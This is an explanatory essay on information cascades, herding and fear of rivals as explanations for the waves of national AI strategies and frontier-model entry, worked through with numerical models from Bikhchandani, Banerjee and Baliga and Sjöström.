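# Information cascades and herding in entry into AI races

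## What does it mean to say that an AI race is a herd?

Since 2017 two waves of entrants have joined the competition over artificial intelligence, first governments and then companies. In March 2017 Canada published the first national AI strategy, a document that sets out how a government plans to fund, use and steer the technology. By December 2020 more than 30 other countries and regions had published their own, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021). Governments are still joining, and more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

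The companies' wave followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Several firms then rushed to build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The research group Epoch AI started its search for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as the original GPT-4, with seven developers that had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. Some of these had done AI research for years before ChatGPT, so "entry" here means the decision to compete at the frontier.

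Calling both waves herds does not explain why each company entered. A company might build a frontier model because its own researchers think the model will be profitable, because it has inferred this from a competitor's spending, or because it is afraid to leave the market to the competitor. These cases look much the same from outside, but the company's beliefs differ in each, and so does what would have kept it out.

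### The basic terms

A **private signal** is evidence, visible to only one actor, about whether an action is worth taking. Someone who used to work in a restaurant's kitchen, for example, has a private signal about the food that people reading the menu in the window lack. A signal can be private even when it comes from public information. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) points out that investors may all see the same government statistics and still differ privately over whether to trust them. Two companies can likewise differ over whether to trust the same research paper.

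A **herd** is a run of actors who all make the same choice, for whatever reason. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) recounts a street experiment in which the experimenters' helpers stared up at nothing and drew crowds who stared up as well. People who all open umbrellas when it starts to rain are also a herd in this broad sense, although nobody copied anybody. Many economists use the word more narrowly. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2003), for example, excludes cases like the umbrellas. The broad sense is practical because a researcher can establish that a herd exists by counting, and argue about the reasons afterwards.

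An **information cascade** occurs when an actor's best choice, given what its predecessors did, is the same regardless of its private signal. The standard example comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). A journal referee learns that two other journals have already rejected the paper under review. The referee knows that their own judgement is imperfect, so they treat the rejections as evidence. They are in a cascade only if that evidence is strong enough that they should reject the paper even after liking it.

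A **payoff externality** is a direct effect of one actor's choice on what another gains or loses, apart from any information the choice carries. Email is worth more to each user when more people have it. The effect can also be harmful, as when a second bakery on a street takes customers from the first, even if the first baker learns nothing from its opening.

**Expected participation** is an actor's belief about how many rivals are in the race or will enter it. It is like a concertgoer's guess about how many others will queue early for unreserved seats. The concertgoer uses that guess to decide when to leave home, even though it may be quite wrong.

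### Three explanations of the same wave

Companies may enter an AI race together because each has independently judged the same evidence. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious" herding. If interest rates jump, for example, shares become less attractive and many investors sell at once without reacting to one another. Similarly, ten boards of directors could each have seen how popular ChatGPT was and separately concluded that language models could make money. This is easy to mistake for copying. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015), earlier empirical studies of traders looked for bunched trades and treated the bunching as herd behaviour.

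Learning from others' actions works differently. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine 100 investors considering an emerging market. Privately, 20 think the investment is worthwhile and 80 think it is not. If they pooled what they knew, they would stay out. But they decide one after another, and they see only each other's decisions. If the first few to decide happen to be optimists, they invest. Some of the pessimists then conclude that these investors must know something, so they invest too, which persuades more pessimists. Most of the 100 can end up in a market that most of them had judged a bad investment. A ministry with doubts about AI could reason the same way after seeing a dozen well-advised governments publish strategies. The mechanism works only if the follower believes that the earlier movers had evidence and acted on it.

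Someone who enters a race for fear of a rival needs no such belief. Similarly, in a bank run, a depositor may know that the bank's loans are sound and still hurry to withdraw because she expects the other depositors to withdraw and the cash to run out. Their behaviour changes what she stands to lose by waiting, even though she learns nothing from it about the loans.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work between two companies, neither of which is uncertain about the technology. Each earns 100 a year from an existing product, and building a frontier model costs 30. A company that builds alone gains 25 in new business and ends with 95, so it stays out if it is sure its rival will stay out. If its rival builds and it does not, it loses half its customers and is left with 50. If both build, each keeps 90 before the cost and ends with 60, so a company that is sure its rival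 will build also builds. A company that is unsure what its rival will do earns more on average by building if the chance that the rival builds is above one in three.

Expecting rivals to enter can also keep an actor out, because more entrants usually means a smaller gain for each, as with the bakeries. Fear of rivals explains entry only where a rival's entry increases the loss from staying out by more than it reduces the gain from entering.

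### Blame, pressure and looking modern

People also act alike for reasons beyond these three. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues listed four causes of uniform behaviour that earlier writers had proposed: sanctions on people who deviate, positive payoff externalities, a preference for conforming, and communication, in which early adopters tell later ones what works. They added cascades because none of the four explained why mass behaviour so often collapses after a small shock. Conformity that rests on sanctions, payoffs or taste gets stronger as more people join, but a little contrary news can break a cascade because people who join after it has started add no evidence.

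Sanctions can be as mild as pressure from shareholders who keep asking a chief executive about the AI plan, or from a minister who wants an official to produce a strategy by the autumn. Communication matters for governments too. Stanford HAI lists international cooperation and technical assistance among the things that have helped national AI strategies spread. Such advice can give governments real information about AI, or it can be little more than a generic template.

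Anyone who decides on behalf of others may also herd to avoid blame. Asaba and Lieberman (1999), in *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, observe that companies seldom fire managers for making the same mistake as their rivals, but that managers take heavy blame for a mistake when the rivals got it right. Following others to avoid being wrong alone is known as reputational herding. To an observer it looks like learning from others' choices, but the follower may have inferred nothing about the investment. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, distinguishes the two by who collects the return. In reputational models, an agent gains by convincing an employer or client of being right; in Banerjee's own model, people herd even though they keep everything their choices earn. Ministers and hired executives both answer to somebody, so blame can't be ruled out as a motive in either wave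 of AI entry.

Governments may also copy one another because they want to look modern. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, in *Competition or Imitation?*, describe a school of sociology in which organisations imitate one another to match what people regard as legitimate behaviour. This seems more plausible for AI strategies than for frontier models, if only because a document is much cheaper than a training run. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR compared 18 early strategies and found that industrialisation was the top priority in eight and scientific research in seven. These differences could mean that governments acted independently, or that they copied the idea of having a strategy and chose the contents themselves.

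### What trace each explanation would leave

Business researchers have faced this sorting problem for decades. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, divide the many theories of imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, firms follow others that they believe are better informed. In rivalry-based theories, they copy to keep up with competitors or to soften competition. Firms that separately judge the same evidence and make the same choice fall outside both groups, because they are not imitating each other. Balzano and Giachetti (2026), in *Revisiting speed of imitation from a competitive dynamics perspective*, still use these two groups of motives, and they insist that imitation must be a deliberate response to an identifiable rival, which excludes chance resemblance.

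One way to tell the groups apart is to look at whom firms copy. A firm in search of information should follow large, well-informed firms, while a firm worried about its position should match rivals of its own size and type. Asaba and Lieberman tested this in the Japanese soft drink industry, where copying is common. For example, one company launched a honey drink in 1985, the large producer Suntory followed in 1986, and 28 firms launched one in 1989 alone. They found support for the information explanation in brand-new categories, which firms entered when they saw larger competitors do so, and for the rivalry explanation in established categories, where firms tended to match competitors with similar resources.

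The test is suggestive, but a big firm's entry may also make the product respectable and create demand for it. Smaller firms would then follow because the market has improved, rather than because the entry told them something about it. Frontier AI is an even harder case because the company with the best private evidence about the technology is often also the most dangerous competitor. A rival that copies it could be trusting its judgment about the technology or trying not to fall behind.

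Whom an actor copies is therefore only part of the evidence. The table sets out what else to look for.

| Explanation | Whose private evidence was overridden? | What news moves the decision? | Would the actor enter alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judgement on shared evidence | Nobody's | News about the technology | Yes |
| Learning from others' actions | The follower's, if it pointed the other way | News about the technology, including whatever others' moves reveal about it | Not on its own evidence |
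| Entry because the actor expects rivals to enter | Possibly nobody's; the entrant may go in with its doubts intact | News about rivals, even if it reveals nothing about the technology | No, or later and on a smaller scale |

By the usual test, as Bikhchandani and Sharma describe it, an investor herds if she would have stayed out without knowing what others did, but goes in once she knows. This test rules out investors who enter together only because they have the same evidence. It doesn't distinguish an investor who learns from others' entry from one who enters for fear of losing to them, since both would pass. Telling them apart requires news that affects only one of those motives.

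Suppose a court bars the leading AI company from the market over an unrelated accounting fraud. A company that entered because of what it learned from the leader has no reason to stop, because the technology is as promising as before. A company that entered only because it feared the leader no longer has that reason to race. Now suppose instead that the leader keeps building, but its leaked files show that it never had any special evidence, only a hunch. The company that learned from the leader should reconsider, but the company that feared it has no new reason to, because the threat is just as large.

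Real events usually mix these causes. The release of ChatGPT was both public evidence of what a language model could do and a competitor's move. Actors can also have mixed motives. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that data on purchases and prices alone are enough to separate the causes of herding, mainly because such data rarely include what the participants expected. For AI, records of what decision makers believed at the time are therefore more useful than another count of who entered and when.

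### Right herds, wrong herds and reasonable people

A herd may be right, because a cascade can settle on the correct choice as well as the wrong one. If the first movers had good evidence, their followers benefit from it without paying for the research. A herd can also be mistaken even when everyone in it is rational. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Herding through booms and busts*, model an economy in which new technologies arrive with unknown quality and rational investors watch one another. Booms and busts can still follow when the technology turns out to be unproductive.

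Banerjee illustrates how sensible individual choices can add up to a bad result with an example of 100 diners who arrive one at a time and choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, at 51 per cent to 49. Each diner also has a private signal of equal quality, and 99 of the 100 signals favour B. The one diner whose signal favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner infers the first one's signal from that choice. It cancels her own signal, leaving only general opinion, so she chooses A as well. The third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was, and so on, until all 100 have eaten at A although their combined evidence points overwhelmingly to B. Had the second diner followed her own signal, everybody after her would have gone to B. Banerjee calls this harm to later diners the "herd externality", and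 notes that a group might do better if its first few members had to choose without seeing what anyone else chose.

The two companies in the earlier example also end up worse off than they could be, with 60 each instead of 100, but for a different reason. The diners would choose well if they could see each other's signals. The companies already know everything about the technology and what it will earn them, so publishing more research would not help. Each lacks a good reason to believe that the other will stay out.

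## How can rational actors end up ignoring what they know?

In Banerjee's restaurant example, everyone ate at the wrong place because general opinion leaned slightly one way and the first diner to arrive had misleading evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues also published a model in 1992, one simple enough to work through by hand. Neither option is favored at the start and the actors are fully rational, yet from very early in the queue, most of them ignore their own evidence.

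People decide one after another whether to adopt a new technology. Adopting costs 1/2 and brings in 1 if the technology is good and nothing if it is bad. The two are equally likely at the start, and it makes sense to adopt when the chance that the technology is good exceeds one half. Each person also has a private signal that is right with probability p, which lies between one half and one. When p is 0.6, a good technology produces an encouraging signal 60 per cent of the time, and a bad one does so 40 per cent of the time. For a technology of a given quality, whether one person's signal is right doesn't affect the chance that the next person's is. Everyone can see what earlier people chose, but not the signals behind those choices. Anyone who finds the two options equally attractive tosses a coin.

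### Ann, Bob and Carol

In their later review, Bikhchandani and colleagues call the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has nobody to watch, so she adopts if her signal is encouraging and rejects if it is discouraging. Everyone after her can work out her signal from her choice.

Suppose Ann adopts. If Bob's signal is encouraging too, he has two pieces of evidence in favour and adopts. If his signal is discouraging, it cancels hers and leaves him at even odds, so he tosses a coin.

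Carol sees two adoptions. She knows that Ann's signal was encouraging and that Bob's probably was, though he may have had a discouraging signal and tossed a coin. To see how much the two adoptions are worth as evidence, she compares how likely they are in each case:

- If the technology is good, Ann adopts with probability p. Bob then adopts if his signal is encouraging (probability p) or if it is discouraging and the coin favours adoption (probability (1−p)/2). The chance of two adoptions is p(1+p)/2, which is 48 per cent when p is 0.6.
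- If the technology is bad, the same reasoning gives (1−p)(2−p)/2, or 28 per cent.

The odds that the technology is good are therefore 48 to 28, a probability of about 63 per cent, before Carol looks at her own signal. A discouraging signal is one and a half times as likely when the technology is bad as when it is good, so it reduces the odds to 32 to 28, or 53 per cent. That is still above one half, so she adopts the technology despite her own signal.

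A more accurate signal would not have changed Carol's mind, because Ann's and Bob's signals would have been more accurate too. After two adoptions and one discouraging signal, the odds are (1+p) to (2−p), which favour adoption whenever the signals' accuracy, p, is above one half.

Carol is now in an information cascade, because she would have adopted regardless of her signal. The next person knows this, so he learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same problem she did, so he adopts too, and so does everyone after him. Two rejections at the start produce a cascade of rejection in the same way. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their signals must have been opposite and cancel out, so Carol is in the same position Ann was. A cascade starts as soon as adoptions outnumber rejections by two, or the reverse.

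The order of the signals can therefore decide the result. If the first two people get encouraging signals and the next two get discouraging ones, everybody adopts, but if the two discouraging signals come first, everybody rejects.

### How often the cascade is wrong

Suppose that the technology is good and p is 0.6. Ann and Bob both adopt 48 per cent of the time, which starts a correct cascade, and both reject 28 per cent of the time, which starts a wrong one. In the remaining 24 per cent they split, and the next two people start afresh with the same chances. This goes on until some pair agrees, so the share of cascades that are wrong is 28 out of 76, or 37 per cent. For any accuracy p, the chance of ending in a wrong cascade is

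(1−p)(2−p) / [2(1−p+p²)]

which gives 25 per cent at p = 0.7. There is little hope of avoiding a cascade altogether, since that would take pair after pair of people who disagree. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has started is below 0.1 per cent.

The table compares the cascade with two alternatives. In one, a person acts on her own signal without watching anyone else. In the other, 100 people pool their signals and go with the majority.

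| Accuracy of each signal (p) | Wrong when acting alone | Wrong in a cascade | Wrong after pooling 100 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6% | under 0.01% |

At p = 0.6, a hundred pooled signals give the right answer about 98 per cent of the time. Someone who watches a hundred others choose before her is right 63 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 60 per cent she would have managed alone. Nearly all of the evidence stays private because the people who hold it didn't act on it.

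A herd can even rest on one person's signal. Suppose that Ann's signal is right 61 per cent of the time and everyone else's 60 per cent. When Bob's signal contradicts Ann's choice, he now copies her instead of flipping a coin, because her signal is slightly more reliable. Everyone after him copies her too. They are right 61 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 63 per cent they would have reached if Ann had been no better informed than the rest. The 1992 paper calls people like Ann fashion leaders. According to the review, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the juniors from simply following the most respected judge.

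Evidence also usually costs something, whereas people in the basic model get it for free. If each person must pay for a signal, Ann may buy one, but Bob will not, however cheap it is, because copying Ann would be at least as good as any other choice whatever his signal showed. The same is true of everyone behind him, so the whole queue depends on Ann's single purchase. A company that skips its own expensive study of a technology because a competitor has already committed to it may be reasoning sensibly, but it is a mistake to count the two companies' decisions as separate judgements.

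### Why a long cascade is no safer than a short one

In an adoption cascade at p = 0.6, a well-informed observer puts the chance that the technology is good at 63 per cent after two adoptions. She should still put it at 63 per cent after two thousand, because the adoptions after the second add no information.

Now suppose someone publishes a discouraging test result that is as reliable as one person's private signal. The chance that the technology is good falls to 53 per cent. The next person to decide will adopt if her own signal is encouraging, which raises the chance to 63 per cent, and reject if it is discouraging, which lowers it to 43 per cent. She is using her own evidence again, so the people behind her can learn from what she does. The cascade has stopped, even though the test result need not prove the crowd wrong and the next person may well adopt anyway. A public signal slightly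 weaker than a private one can also stop a cascade.

Once a cascade is under way, a little public evidence can therefore make the correct outcome much more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that 1,000 people choosing in turn, each with a private signal that is right 75 per cent of the time, end in the correct cascade 81 per cent of the time if there is no public news. An average of one public signal per 1,000 people raises this to 86 per cent, and ten raise it to 98 per cent. But news that arrives before anyone has moved can do harm. If it is just slightly more accurate than a private signal, everyone follows it from the start, as they would follow a slightly better-informed Ann.

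Sometimes the suspicion that circumstances have changed can reverse a cascade. In another of their examples, signals are right 90 per cent of the time, and after the hundredth person there is a 5 per cent chance that the right choice has switched. The crowd's behaviour then switches more than 9 per cent of the time. People know how little evidence the old cascade contained, so with a small doubt they start following their own signals again, which are occasionally wrong.

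All this assumes that people understand how little a long run of adopters proves. If someone mistakes ten adopters for ten independent judgements at p = 0.6, she will be 98 per cent sure that the technology is good when she should be 63 per cent sure. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes several models in which people make this mistake, become more confident as the crowd grows, and no longer change course after one discouraging report. A herd that survives bad news could therefore still have begun with people learning from one another, if its members mistook imitation for independent judgement.

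### One right answer among many

In the restaurant example, the slight lean in general opinion towards A has the same effect as a second adopter in the binary model, so one customer at A is enough to start a cascade there, while B needs a lead of two. If B is the better restaurant and each diner's signal is right 60 per cent of the time, the crowd settles on A about 53 per cent of the time. A general opinion of 51 to 49 is almost worthless as evidence, yet it makes the crowd more likely to settle on the worse restaurant than the better one.

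Banerjee used the restaurants only to introduce his full model, in which the options are all the points on a line. Exactly one option earns a return, so a near miss earns nothing. Each person has a signal with probability α. The signal points to the right option with probability β and otherwise to a random one. People see earlier choices but can't tell whether the people who made them had signals.

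In Banerjee's model, herds start with people who have no evidence, whereas in the binary model everyone has some evidence and herds start when people override it. Suppose the first person has a signal and follows it, and the second has no signal and copies the first. The third person sees two people at the same spot. The second may have been copying, but she may also have had her own signal that agreed with the first, and agreement is more likely if the spot is right. So the third person joins them even if her own signal points elsewhere.

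She makes one exception, when her signal points to an option that somebody has already chosen. She can then be certain that the option is right, because two false signals have no real chance of landing on the same point of the line. A true signal can therefore correct the crowd's choice only if someone before her has already picked the right option.

For a wrong crowd to last forever, the first signal must be false, and somebody without a signal must come along and copy before anyone with a true one acts. Banerjee calculated the chance that nobody ever finds the right option, however many people take part:

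(1−α)(1−β) / [1 − α(1−β)]

If half the people have signals and half the signals are right, this comes to one in three. If the same people had chosen without seeing each other's choices, about a quarter of them would have been right, and in a large population somebody would almost certainly have found the answer.

A group can gain a lot by hiding its first few choices, as Banerjee suggested. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the first 20 people can't see what the others choose. Those with signals follow them and the rest guess. There is about a 98 per cent chance that at least two of the 20 have true signals and so choose the same spot. Everyone after the first 20 can then see this match, which is very unlikely to be an accident, and chooses correctly.

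The first 20 give up the chance to copy one another, but anyone who did not yet know her place in a long queue would accept the rule. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly suggest that a patient seeking a second opinion might do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said.

### When cascades do not form

Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, traces wrong herds in these models to a combination of three conditions: people ignore how their choices affect what others can learn, they choose between a few fixed options, and their private signals have limited strength. Changing either of the last two can prevent a wrong herd from lasting.

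Carol ignored her signal because no signal she could have received would have outweighed two adoptions. At p = 0.6, a signal can shift the odds by a factor of 1.5 at most, and the two adoptions had already put them at 1.7 to 1 in favor of adopting. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) shows that society can settle on the wrong choice for good when signals have limited strength, but not when they can be of any strength. In the latter case, most signals may be weak, but there is always some chance, however small, of one strong enough to outweigh any given weight of past choices. Sooner or later somebody receives such a signal and acts on it, and the people who choose next pay attention because they know that only strong evidence would have made that person break from the herd.

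Still, the crowd may learn very slowly. As it becomes more confident, fewer people dissent, and each additional person who conforms provides less information. Vives reports a result by the economist Christophe Chamley that, in such a model, the crowd's remaining error shrinks no faster than one over the number of people who have chosen. If people could see each other's signals, the error would shrink exponentially.

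Economists disagree about how much weight to give this. Vives thinks slow learning is a robust prediction but wrong herds are not. Bikhchandani and colleagues reply, in effect, in their review that no data could distinguish extremely rare decisive signals from nonexistent ones, and that even a small cost of gathering evidence stops the learning anyway. The dispute hardly matters for a few dozen governments or a handful of companies, because a group that small could easily include no one with decisive evidence.

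Strong signals may also fail to help when people want different things. Smith and Sørensen show that a crowd can then remain split between two choices forever, with nobody learning anything from past choices. An observer who sees a company adopt a technology cannot tell whether the company had good evidence or unusual needs. In *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024) found a general condition under which society eventually chooses correctly, which depends jointly on people's preferences and their information.

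A finer range of choices can also prevent cascades. If Carol could choose how much to invest, and earned more the closer she came to the ideal amount, a discouraging signal would make her invest slightly less. Those who chose after her could then infer her signal from the amount she invested. Banerjee's model allows infinitely many choices and still produces herds, but only because a choice close to the right one earns nothing, so nobody has a reason to adjust slightly.

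However, adding just a few options can make matters worse. In an example from the review, each person has a signal that is right 70% of the time, and loses more the further their choice is from the truth. With only "yes" and "no" available, the first person follows her signal and others learn from her choice. If she can also choose a halfway option, she takes it regardless of her signal, because it limits her possible loss. Everyone after her does the same, and nobody learns anything from these choices. A small pilot project may likewise look like a sensible compromise to each organisation that starts one, while the others learn nothing from it about what that organisation knows.

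Cascades also fail if people can see each other's signals. Someone may still act against her own evidence, but others can see that evidence too, and enough contrary signals will eventually change what the crowd does. Watching others' actions more closely is a poor substitute for seeing their signals. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) studied people who act repeatedly while watching one another. It found that when signals are normally distributed around the truth, a group of any size that sees only actions learns more slowly in the long run than four people who share their signals. A laboratory experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) found a similar pattern. Larger groups learned faster only when people could see signals as well as actions.

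### What to check in a real case

Whether a real wave of adoption could be a cascade depends on how closely it fits the model's assumptions. The actors must move in sequence, and later ones must be able to see what earlier ones did. A perfect queue isn't necessary, and a running total of adoptions minus rejections works as well as the full history. The date that matters is the date of the decision, which may come long before the announcement. A ministry that settled on an AI strategy in the autumn learned nothing from one that another country published the following spring. (When actors can choose their own moment to move, waiting becomes informative as well.)

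Rejections are harder to see than adoptions, because a government that considers an AI strategy and drops the idea usually leaves no document for others to count. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model in which people see only how many others have adopted and don't know their own place in the order of decisions. A cascade of rejection can't start in this model, because someone who sees no adoptions may be one of the first to decide, but a cascade of adoption eventually starts in any large enough population, whether or not adopting is a good idea. If people have some idea of how many others have already had the chance to adopt, both kinds of cascade are possible.

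A cascade also requires that the evidence behind the early moves stay at least partly hidden. Companies publish research, hire each other's staff and talk to the same investors, so some of what they know gets out. This weakens the case for a cascade but doesn't rule it out. The review shows that wrong cascades can last forever even when each person sees the private signal of the person just before her. Talk is also less convincing than action when the talker has something to sell, so the billions a competitor spends on AI are stronger evidence than its enthusiasm.

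In the basic model, people choose without knowing how earlier choices turned out. Real adopters often find out, and this can end a herd. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1952 study of 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village. A hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3 per cent, because the villagers had decided that the new maize tasted worse.

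But visible results show only how the chosen option performed. Suppose one project will either gain or lose 1, another will either gain or lose 2, and each outcome is equally likely. If the first person tries the smaller project and gains 1, everyone after her may keep choosing it, because a certain gain of 1 is better than a gamble that averages zero. Nobody then finds out whether the larger project would have gained 2. Similarly, healthy profits among companies that invested in AI would not show what the money could have earned elsewhere.

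Actors may also see others' results without seeing the choices that led to them. In *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) give the example of a drug company's chief executive who can see how well a competitor's drug works but not the research strategy behind it. They find that learning can fail in such cases, especially when private signals are good. A farmer, for example, might see her neighbour's healthy crop but not how he planted it. If he knows little about the soil, she can assume that he used the method most people recommend, and she can learn from the crop whether that method suits the soil. If he knows the soil well, the healthy crop may mean only that he picked the right method, and she can't tell which one it was.

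Finally, the model has no payoff externalities, whereas competing companies affect one another's profits. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this sometimes strengthens the case that companies learn from one another. A first takeover bid for a company pushes up the price, which should deter rival bidders, yet it often attracts them. This suggests that they have learned something from it about the company's value. The inference fails where a rival's move also makes staying out less attractive, as it may in frontier AI.

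## What changes when the others are rivals?

A maize grower who copies her neighbours' choice of seed loses nothing when they prosper, but companies building frontier AI models compete with each other. Like a first takeover bid, one company's entry can encourage others by suggesting that the prize is real, but it also lowers their chance of winning and may make staying out worse for them. Whether it makes sense to join in depends on the size of each effect.

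### A race for a prize of 100

Suppose a new technology may or may not work. If it does, one of the n companies that entered the race wins a prize, V, of 100, and each entrant has the same chance of winning. Entry costs 40, win or lose. Each of the winner's rivals also loses an amount, D, whether or not it entered. D could be the value of an older product that the winner's product replaces. If the technology doesn't work, nobody wins V or loses D, and each entrant has wasted 40.

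Let q be a company's belief that the technology will deliver. With at least one rival in the race, a company that stays out expects to lose qD. A company that enters wins V with probability 1/n and otherwise loses D, so it expects q[V/n − D(n−1)/n] − 40. Subtracting one from the other shows that entering is better when

q(V + D)/n > 40.

D appears next to V because the winner collects the prize and also avoids the loss. If no rival is in the race, the company can't lose to one, so it enters if qV is more than 40.

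A company with a discouraging private signal has a q of 0.3, because the technology had an even chance of delivering before anyone looked into it and signals are right 70 per cent of the time. Entering alone would bring in 30 on average and cost 40, so the company stays out.

Then a rival enters. The company infers that the rival had an encouraging signal, which cancels its own discouraging one and brings q back to 0.5. If each entrant could win its own prize of 100, the company would now expect to win 50, more than the entry cost of 40, and would follow the rival in, as Carol followed Ann and Bob. But there is only one prize. **Crowding**, the fall in each entrant's expected gain as more actors enter, cuts the company's expected winnings from 50 to 25. If D is zero, the company stays out despite the encouraging news. If D is 100, entering is worth 50 more than staying out, before subtracting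 the entry cost, so the company enters.

The table gives the company's expected results when one rival is already in.

| Belief that the technology delivers (q) | Loss if a rival wins (D) | Enter | Stay out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | −25 | 0 | Stay out |
| 0.5 | 0 | −15 | 0 | Stay out |
| 0.3 | 100 | −40 | −30 | Stay out |
| 0.5 | 100 | −40 | −50 | Enter |
| 0.3 | 200 | −55 | −60 | Enter |

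With D at 100 and q at 0.5, the company expects to lose 40 by entering and 50 by staying out, so it enters. It needs both the better evidence and the threat of losing 100, because it would not enter if q were still 0.3 or if D were zero. It would therefore be pointless to ask what percentage of its entry is due to copying and what percentage to fear.

### Entry with nothing to learn

The last row of the table involves no learning. Suppose two companies both put q at 0.3, neither thinks the other knows anything useful, and D is 200. If neither enters, each gets 0, and a company that entered alone would expect to lose 10. If both enter, each expects to lose 55, but one that dropped out would expect to lose 60. Both situations are stable, since neither company can do better by changing only its own decision.

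Whether both companies enter or both stay out depends on what each expects the other to do. A company should enter if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to enter. If D were 400, a 22 per cent chance would be enough. Two companies with identical technology, costs and evidence could race in one industry and not in another because their expectations of each other differed.

Unless a company learns something from its first rival, the rival's entry makes entering more attractive only if the company would lose more from defeat than it would gain from victory. For a company alone, entering is worth qV before the cost of entry. With one rival in, it is worth q(V + D)/2 more than staying out, which exceeds qV only if D exceeds V. An established search company might stand to lose that much to a chatbot, but a start-up with no existing customers is less likely to.

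Economists call an action a **strategic complement** if it becomes more attractive to one actor when others take it, and a **strategic substitute** if it becomes less attractive. Entry in this example can be both. With q at 0.3 and D at 200, the advantage of entering, before subtracting the cost, is 30 for a company alone, 45 with one rival in, and 30 with two. A third company would stay out, even though it stands to lose as much from a rival's success as the others did. Fear of rivals can therefore start a race even if some companies with the same fear don't enter.

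Crowding can also make later entrants reveal more of what they know. If D is again 100 and the first company entered on an encouraging signal, the second enters whatever its signal, so observers learn nothing about the technology from its entry. With two companies already in, a third with a discouraging signal puts q at 0.5 and stays out, because half of 200 shared three ways is only 33. With an encouraging signal, it puts q at 0.84 and enters, because entry is then worth 56. Without crowding, it would have entered either way. In this case, the third company's decision is therefore better evidence than the second's of whether the technology is any good.

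Bad news about the technology can stop companies that fear a rival as well as those that imitate one. In the race with D at 200, if q falls from 0.3 to 0.25, the advantage of entering against one rival drops to 37.5 and both companies stay out, because a rival's technology is a threat only if it works. So if a company abandons AI after a run of disappointing results, we can't tell from that which motive it had.

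The example simplifies a good deal. In a real race, a small late entrant seldom has the same chance as a large early one, and companies choose how much to spend instead of paying a fixed 40. They can also wait, or move early to discourage others. The first company in the D = 100 race had good reason to consider these options, because it expected to gain 30 when it entered alone but expects to lose 40 once the second company follows.

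Three other assumptions matter more for AI: each company knows its rival's costs, its decision-makers care only about the company's results, and racing harms only the loser.

### A small chance that the other side is committed

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how a government that believes its rival is almost certainly peaceful can still end up in an arms race with it when neither side knows the other's costs.

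In their model, two governments decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds incurs a cost, c, which can include political and moral costs. Only that government knows its c. If the other side does not build, the builder also gains a small amount, µ. A government that does not build while the other does loses d. A few governments have costs below µ and would build whatever the other side did. The rest would hold back if they were sure the other side would too.

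Suppose that costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, that µ is 5 and that d is 120. Then 5 per cent of governments are committed to building. A government with a cost of 10 does not want to build against a peaceful neighbour, since it would gain only 5. But there is a 5 per cent chance that the neighbour is committed, so a government that stays unarmed loses 6 on average. Building has a cost of 10 and an average gain of 4.75, for a net loss of 5.25. This is the smaller loss, so the government builds.

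The same goes for every government with a cost of up to 10.75. The neighbour can work this out too, so each side now puts the chance that the other builds at almost 11 per cent. Governments with costs of up to 17 then build too, which raises the chance again, so those with costs of up to 25 build, then 34, then 44. After nine steps, even a government with a cost of 100 builds. This all happens in the governments' reasoning, before either has built anything. Everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had built, including the committed governments, which pay for weapons that give them no lead.

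This spread of fear resembles a cascade, but neither side learns anything about what the weapons are worth. Both sides move at once, and neither can infer the other's costs from its own.

For the fear to reach everyone, there must be enough governments at each level of reluctance. Baliga and Sjöström require that, for every possible cost c, the share of governments with lower costs, multiplied by d, is at least c. In the example, this share times 120 is always 1.2 times c, so the condition holds. If 5 per cent of governments were committed and all the others had costs above 50, the fear would not spread, because a 5 per cent risk of losing 120 is too small to justify a cost above 50. The fear also doesn't spread if everyone knows that one side's costs are high.

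Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, call d the motive of fear and µ the motive of greed, and assume that some governments have costs too high for them ever to arm. These governments limit how far the fear spreads. With the same costs as before but d reduced to 80, one government in five never arms, and the fear stops spreading once the 20 per cent with the lowest costs are arming. With d at 95, it stops once half are arming. A fairly small change in how much governments dread falling behind can therefore greatly change how many of them race.

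One way to apply the model to AI is to look for actors that could comfortably stay out of the race. A government that expects to buy AI services from abroad on good terms, or a chip company that sells to every competitor, may lose less by staying out than it would spend on building a frontier model. If everybody knows there are many such actors, the others have less reason to fear that everyone will enter. The argument works best for a few companies or countries that each believe defeat would be ruinous and know little about one another's plans.

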